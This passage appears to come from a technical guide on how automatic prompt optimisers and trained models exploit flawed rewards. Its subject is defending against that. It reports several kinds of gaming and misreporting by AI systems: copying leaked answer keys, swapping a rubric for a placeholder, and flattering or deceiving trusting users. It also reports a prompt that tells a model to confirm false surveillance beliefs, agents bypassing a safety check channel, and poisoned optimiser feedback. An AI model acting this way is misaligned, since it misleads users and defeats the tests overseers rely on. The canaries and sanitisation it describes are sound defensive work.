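Some failures had little to do with the judge. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's output no longer contained any ratings. The scoring software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because the average human rating was closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder. Checking that the output still had the required format would have prevented this.

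In another case, the software that imported human reviews recorded some faulty contract clauses as acceptable. When the assistant correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A panel of judges wouldn't have helped, because every judge would have applied the same wrong label. At the support shop, a colleague could check the labels behind any proposal to delete a rule, such as the one on clearance items. That takes time, but there should seldom be a good reason to delete company policy.

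### Leaked answers and canary items

Some of the assistants in Wahi's field report could read files, including saved results from earlier tests. They found the expected answers and copied them. On 47 contract cases, runs with copied answers scored 100%, while the same assistant scored 68.1% without file access or the saved results.

The perfect score revealed the leak because one case had a mistaken stored answer, which required the assistant to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so any run that gave it probably had access to the answer key. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose and calls them canaries. The shop could add a ticket whose stored answer is a refund of $41.17 on an order that doesn't exist. If the assistant ever produces that figure, someone should look for a leak.

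A canary can detect leaked answers even if nobody knows how they leaked, but it wouldn't have caught the boilerplate, which didn't need an answer key. It might also miss an assistant that copies answers only when it is unsure. Passing a canary is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, since an ambiguous case or a scoring bug could produce the same result. Canaries should be left out of the average score because they would reward the wrong answer. If the operator knows how the answers leak, removing access to the files is a stronger protection.

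### New questions and an independent judge

Wahi set aside up to a fifth of the cases as a protected test set, whose contents the optimiser never saw. In the largest set, one round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 protected ones. However, the gain on the protected set amounts to only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could move the result by one. The other protected sets had only four to eight cases.

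Lumer, Sen and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), using GEPA to tune two prompts for an agent that writes research reports with citations. GEPA had 24 training and 24 validation tasks, and the final test had 500 tasks on entirely different topics. Language models scored whether each cited source supported its claim, and a wrong answer to the question reduced the whole score to zero.

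The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks but less than half as much on the new topics, from 0.702 to 0.781. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to luck in picking the best of seven candidates on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. The same kind of luck inflated Slingshot's measured gains. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key copied from the training tasks, but the key did not raise the score even on the questions it came from, so it does not explain the difference.

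The form of the feedback also mattered. In the main version, GEPA received separate comments on each part of the score, such as whether a source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. When Lumer and colleagues reduced these comments to a single number, the tuned prompts did worse on new topics than the original.

Testing on new topics can reveal a prompt that has memorised its training tasks, but not one that has been tuned to suit the judge, because the judge is the same. Lumer and colleagues therefore also used a judge from another family of models, and the gain persisted. An operator needs to test with both new topics and an independent judge. The protected set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the shop keeps choosing whichever prompt scores best on it, the chosen prompts gradually become fitted to that set, even though the optimiser never reads a protected ticket.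 The shop therefore needs one more set that it uses only once, at the end.

### Limits on edits

Wahi's system also limits how much the optimiser can change at a time, normally rejecting any revision with more than two edits to the instructions or more than one new example. Enforcing these limits is sensible and takes very little computation. In one fully recorded run, diagnosing failures and writing and reviewing the revision took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

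Over roughly 50 rounds, the automatic controls stepped in 13 times:

| Reason | Times |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The new text told the assistant to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The revision added too many examples | 2 |
| The revision replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The assistant passed a canary | 1 |

A language model reviewer had approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, so its approval couldn't replace running the tests. The two rejections for extra examples weren't clear cases of hacking, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per round while the automatic check allowed only one.

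Limiting edits to a prompt doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour can change. One edit can replace a whole page, and many small edits can add up to a list of answers. The limit mainly keeps each change small enough for people to read, so the operator still has to test what the new prompt does.

### User approval as a reward

Customer ratings can be exploited, as an artificial judge can, because they reward whatever makes people click the approval button. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

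This kind of behaviour is hard to see in averages. If 2% of the shop's customers are easily flattered, and their approval rises from 40% to 90%, overall approval rises by only one percentage point. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about four of these customers. To find the problem, the shop would have to read the conversations of the customers whose ratings rose most.

OpenAI had a related problem with a live product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept the flattery in check. Its standard evaluations and A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

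In both cases, training changed the model's weights, so the results are evidence about the reward but don't show that a prompt optimiser would find the same tactics. However, a system prompt can easily include an instruction to praise the customer, or to do so only when the customer seems upset. A sycophancy check like Slingshot's is a sensible control, but it covers only the kinds of flattery its designers thought to test.

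### Corrupted feedback

Outsiders can also corrupt a reward deliberately. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite its own system prompt over 50 steps, using scores that were supposed to measure helpfulness. The model answered about 7% of harmful requests at the start, and they measured the largest rise in that share.

When the score was an ordinary measure of helpfulness, filling the training data with harmful requests did not raise the share. The optimiser responded with a more cautious prompt. When the score measured only correctness, the same requests raised the share by 0.18 even though nobody had tampered with the feedback, so using a score that ignores safety can be enough to weaken safety.

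Corrupted feedback had a larger effect. An attacker who controlled the score could raise the share by up to 0.48. An attacker without access to the scoring model who could influence what the optimiser took to be feedback raised it by 0.23. Clearly marking which text came from users reduced that rise to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score, but the share still peaked at about 0.15, twice its starting level.

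The support shop should therefore keep customers' messages separate from its colleagues' notes when it passes both to an optimiser. This does not protect against someone who can change the scores. Against this, Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and investigating large differences between them, but they have not tested the idea.

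## Reading and removing bad instructions in an optimised prompt

If an optimiser teaches the support assistant to flatter customers, the shop can open the prompt and look for the sentence responsible. Nobody can do that with a fine-tuned model, because its learned behaviour is spread across billions of numbers. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested this advantage in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* by using the same flawed rewards for GEPA and for reinforcement learning on the weights, then comparing how clearly the resulting text revealed the exploit.

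### Three deliberately flawed rewards

Each of their three environments had a known flaw in its reward, so they knew which exploit to look for.

| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | The hinted answer if there is a hint, and the correct answer otherwise |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who ask about false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users whose stored history shows that they follow AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical users |
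| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, then criticise the result | Confident claims that the chain is sound, because the grading model reads the criticism and may reject any link it questions |

The second environment draws on Carroll's earlier work with Williams on models trained with user ratings.

### Reading the prompt or the chain of thought

People usually look for reward hacking in a trained model by reading its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. This works best for exploits that take planning, such as faking a test result in a program. Agreeing with a user takes no planning, so the chain of thought may never mention it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a reward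 without revealing it in their reasoning. Some models also run with reasoning switched off, so there is no chain of thought to read.

Biddulph and Carroll compared GEPA and weight training at similar rates of hacking. They checked whether GEPA's system prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. In all three environments, a significant majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently.

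One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy explicitly tells the model to search the user's history and classify the user as a sceptic or a believer. Sceptics are defined as users who consult doctors or lawyers and check facts, and the model is told to explain their suspicion as stress or a thinking error. Believers are defined as users who act on advice without review, and the model is told to confirm their suspicion and cite covert surveillance or quantum technology. In their reasoning, the trained models only sometimes acknowledged that the user's belief was false, and very rarely mentioned the user's level of trust. With the GEPA prompt, the model explained the strategy clearly in its chain of thought, presumably because it was following written instructions.

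The choice of environments favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. The gap may be smaller for programming exploits. A monitor can also read many replies from the same model. If 10% of replies mentioned the exploit, someone who read 30 of them would have a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1% did, they would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance. Even a low rate of mentions can therefore reveal that a model has a bad habit, though it isn't enough to stop each bad reply as it happens.

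Turpin and colleagues try to improve the chain of thought itself. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tune the model to acknowledge when a hint in the question has influenced its answer. This requires having access to the weights and deciding in advance which influences the model should learn to acknowledge. Reading a prompt requires neither, although the reader still has to recognise an exploit.

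### Deleting the bad instructions

When an optimised prompt describes an exploit, the operator can delete those instructions and keep the rest, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitisation. Hacking that a monitor finds in a chain of thought can't be removed from the model so directly. They used a language model to sanitise the prompts, but each GEPA run produces only one prompt, so a person could reasonably do it by hand. After sanitisation, the proxy reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the model hacked less often. Sanitisation also kept much of the prompts' useful advice, such as how to find the best answer or structure a reply.

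They also wrote a procedure that automatically deletes parts of a prompt that do not contribute to the reward. It removed the sycophancy prompt's long rules about bold type and paragraph length, leaving little more than the two types of user and the matching replies. An exploit is easier to find in the shorter prompt, but that prompt may be unsafe to deploy because the procedure can delete rules that no training ticket tested.

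Deleting an exploit from a prompt tuned on narrow data doesn't make the prompt a general one. Biddulph and Carroll sanitised the shortened sycophancy prompt by hand. The sanitised prompt tells the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and recommend steps such as therapy. That suits an environment in which the users' ideas are false or speculative, but it would be poor advice for someone whose employer really does monitor her laptop.

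The shop could test a suspicious sentence by deleting it and scoring the same tickets again with both the proxy reward and an independent measure, such as a colleague's grades.

| Proxy reward after deletion | Independent quality after deletion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The sentence exploits the reward |
| Falls | Falls | The sentence helps with the task |
| No change | Falls | The sentence states a rule that the reward ignores |
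| No change | No change | The sentence has no effect on these tickets, but may matter on rare ones |

The final prompt doesn't record why the optimiser added each sentence. *Reflection in the Dark* criticises GEPA-style methods for this, because the search that produces the readable text remains a black box. Its alternative method labels each proposed revision with the hypothesis behind it. A shop that uses GEPA could get some of the same benefit by saving every revision with the failed tickets that led to it.

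### Leftover phrases

In a few cases, the sanitising model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still caused some hacking, though less than the full prompt did. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a Python script that checked for a particular answer. The prompted model copied that answer more often if its system prompt said "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script." In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. A model can also learn the exploit from examples of hacked replies, without any explanation.

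Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably find such phrases by looking for anything odd. That seems right for "Quantum" in a customer-support prompt, but not every exploit looks odd. In the contract-review case, an instruction to use the legal terms the judge favoured would have looked like house style. Wahi therefore distinguishes between reviewing an edit to see whether the text seems reasonable and reviewing the outputs to see whether the edit changed behaviour appropriately. Only a review of the outputs would be likely to catch the legal-terms instruction.

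Two other studies contain readable GEPA prompts with questionable rules. In the coding-agent prompt from *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a reviewer could easily find the strings meant for the automatic checker, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", and would probably want to delete them.

The decision is harder in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which used GEPA to tune prompts for teams of agents. The experiment hid the label that marked a case as unsafe and provided a channel for queries. Some optimised prompts contained rules for predicting the answer from visible features of the task, which let the agents succeed without using the channel. GEPA's feedback also omitted the label, and the agents succeeded on new cases, so the prompts had not simply copied the answers. Reading the prompts shows how the agents avoided using the channel, but the operator still has to decide whether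 the rules are a clever solution or a violation of the design. If the channel is meant to make agents check before they act, the rules defeat that purpose even when they are accurate.

Sanitisation also works only while the exploit is only in the prompt. Wahi describes how a prompt can make an exploit more common, how a flawed judge can then select replies that use it, and how training on those replies can store it in the model's weights. Deleting the original instruction then no longer removes the behaviour. A shop that plans to distil its prompt into a model should sanitise and test the prompt first.

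### Habits that need no instruction

An optimised prompt describes changes to the model's behaviour, so it may leave out an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the untuned model often wrote no criticism, even though the task called for it with "a ruthlessly critical eye". Since leaving out criticism already earned reward, there was little need for the optimised prompt to mention it. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to require as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The model then criticised its work by default, so an optimiser had to add an instruction to suppress the criticism.

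If a model already omits criticism in 95% of its replies, an instruction to omit it can affect only the other 5%. The instruction therefore adds little reward, and the optimiser may never find it or may not keep it. The finished prompt would then look harmless even though the assistant exploits the reward in almost every reply.

Such habits are a particular concern because weight training may easily amplify them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards mostly makes a model's existing outputs more or less common. How often a model uses a loophole before training is therefore a natural predictor of whether training will amplify it. The paper also cites an experiment in which hacking made up only 1% of the examples used to train a model, yet the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.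 An optimised prompt could omit the exploits that training would amplify first.

Biddulph and Carroll suggest that anyone using prompt search to audit a reward start with a model that does not already hack it. Before tuning, the support shop could measure how often its assistant breaks each rule, though this will find only the problems that someone thinks to measure.

### Help from a trained teacher

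In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as weight training, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Weight training may also find improvements that GEPA misses, because it makes many small changes rather than a few large ones like GEPA.

Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by training a model on the same task with reinforcement learning and using it as a teacher. They showed GEPA examples of the teacher's replies so that the reflection model could identify and describe the behaviour that scored well. This improved GEPA's results even when they left out the teacher's chain of thought, so the method could be useful with a teacher that has no reasoning text or whose reasoning nobody can follow.

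Because the rewards were flawed, a higher reward could also mean more hacking. This makes a teacher useful for audits, since GEPA can put into words some of what training stored in the weights. The sycophancy prompts often told the model to refer sceptical users to mental-health professionals, because a line in the reward required replies to those users to suggest talking to a human. An engineer who reads such a prompt can correct the reward before anyone trains a model on it. The correction would be to remove the hints from the training questions in Hinted MMLU, and to hide the self-criticism from the grader in Word Chain.

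A clean prompt doesn't prove that the reward is sound. Suppose the untuned model earns 0.60, the best prompt earns 0.80 and the trained teacher earns 0.90. The prompt recovers two-thirds of the teacher's gain, and the remaining third could include gains from an exploit that the reflection model failed to detect or describe. Training a teacher also requires access to some model's weights and enough compute for reinforcement learning, which removes two of the main attractions of prompt tuning.

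### Loopholes that look like good advice

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* examines which exploits different methods find. Each of its 72 simulated environments contains a set of rules and a way of scoring plans made under them. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They tested whether a model would rediscover the loopholes while trying to maximise its score. The other 40 environments contain planted loopholes. Twenty of these are realistic, and the other 20 are versions of the same environments set in a fictional world.

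The model receives the rules and the scoring method and writes a plan in plain language. A second model simulates the result and assigns a score. After each round, the software adds a rule to close every loophole that worked. The researchers used a variant of GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They gave the same number of rollouts to three methods that don't train the weights. Best-of-n sampled all its plans at once. Iterative prompting gave the model the growing list of rules. EvoPrompt used a language model to combine and mutate earlier attempts.

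The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Weight training | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Weight training did best on the real regulations, where 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods. It did not lead on either set of planted loopholes, and best-of-n beat it by 8.5 points in the fictional worlds. The researchers suggest that planted loopholes are easier to exhaust, while continuing to search after each fix is more useful on real regulations. In a social-media example from the study, weight training scored 25 times as high as iterative prompting, but Wahi rightly warns against treating that figure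 as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning hacks.

These results show that a search that doesn't train the model's weights can miss loopholes that training finds, which is another reason not to treat an optimised prompt with no bad instructions as proof that the reward is sound. GEPA was not among the alternatives, so the results don't show what it would have missed.

The plans were all in plain language, but their loopholes were not obvious. One plan for buying airline tickets recommended comparing routes, booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead and taking only carry-on luggage, which sounds like ordinary travel advice. It also included tickets to a city beyond the traveller's real destination, which can be cheaper than a direct ticket. The traveller leaves at the stopover, and a checked bag would continue without them. The plan exploited nine of the ten loopholes that later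 amendments had closed.

When the researchers asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had discovered, it flagged only 37% of them on average. It was fairly reliable when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical warning signs, but often missed loopholes that relied on procedural ambiguity. A language model that sanitises prompts could miss the same kind of loophole. The 37% figure doesn't apply directly, though, because an independent reviewer might do better than a model judging its own plans.

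Closing loopholes one at a time also left much of the problem unsolved. In five environments run for 100 rounds, the number of discovered loopholes kept growing. Many new rules blocked the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism, and later plans used the same mechanism while appearing to comply. Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

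This could happen to the shop if it deletes a bad instruction and then restarts the optimiser with the same reward. For example, it might delete "Discourage customers from pursuing refunds", and the optimiser might later add "Ask for the order number, a photo and the original packaging before discussing a refund". The extra work would make some customers give up, which would still raise the score. The second instruction would be harder to catch because it looks like careful checking. The shop should fix the score before it runs the optimiser again.

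### Prompt policies trained by policy gradient

Biddulph and Carroll tested only GEPA, whose reflection model writes ordinary prose unless someone trains it to do otherwise. A prompt policy trained by policy gradient isn't guaranteed to write readable prompts. If the reward depends only on the task model's replies, a clear prompt and an obscure one that produce the same replies earn the same reward. RLPrompt is the extreme case, producing meaningless strings. *PREFPO* (2026), which introduces a competing optimiser, warns that several methods, including RLPrompt, can produce uninterpretable or seemingly arbitrary prompts.

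A KL penalty makes gibberish unlikely, but it doesn't make the policy disclose an exploit. Under the formula that Korbak and colleagues derived, ideal training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives two prompts, $z_1$ and $z_2$, the relative probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(z_1)}{\pi^*(z_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_2)}\;e^{(r(z_1)-r(z_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose $z_1$ contains an open instruction to confirm the beliefs of trusting users, and $z_2$ contains only an instruction to use impressive technical jargon. If both earn the same reward and the reference model is ten times as likely to write $z_2$ as $z_1$, so is the trained policy. Safety training could easily create this gap by making the model less likely to write openly harmful instructions. Even if $z_1$ earned 0.1 more reward, with a penalty coefficient of $\beta=0.05$ the trained policy would be only 0.74 times as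 likely to write $z_1$ as $z_2$.

Adding a readability score to the reward might help, but the score would be another proxy, which the policy could exploit by writing prompts that are clear and pleasant but incomplete. Biddulph and Carroll's idea of improving their method by training GEPA's reflection model with reinforcement learning raises the same concern. It could produce better prompts, but it would also put optimisation pressure on the model that is supposed to explain the strategy.

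Bad instructions are also easier to find and remove when the policy writes fewer prompts. The policy trained by Singhal and colleagues writes one for a whole benchmark, so a person can read it before release. If a policy writes a new prompt for every ticket, an exploit can be hidden in how it chooses between two harmless instructions. It might write "Be warm and supportive" for trusting customers and "Check the facts carefully" for sceptical ones. Someone reading either prompt couldn't tell that the choice depends on the customer's trust, because that rule is in the policy's weights. The shop would have to compare prompts across groups of customers to find the rule, and deleting a sentence from one prompt would not remove it.

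### Learned settings

A learned temperature, effort level or choice of model has no text to read for signs of an exploit. The shop can still easily inspect a small bandit by printing its choices in a table, but an entry that assigns high effort to refund disputes doesn't show whether customers get better answers or simply give up during the longer wait. If a neural network sets the temperature before every token, the shop has no such table to inspect.

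As with approval ratings, averages can hide a harmful choice. If 2% of customers were easily flattered, and a router sent 90% of them but only 10% of everyone else to a more flattering model, that model would get just 11.6% of all traffic. The shop would notice the difference only if it compared the two groups.

Removing customer history from the router's inputs might not solve the problem, since the wording of a message can also reveal how trusting a customer is. The shop can test for harm by giving a random share of customers a fixed setting and comparing the quality of the replies they receive with that of the replies other customers receive, group by group. If the learned setting does harm, undoing it is easier than sanitising a prompt, because the shop can switch everyone to the fixed setting with no stray phrases left. But the shop then loses anything useful the policy had learned,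 unless it can identify the harmful choices and override only those.
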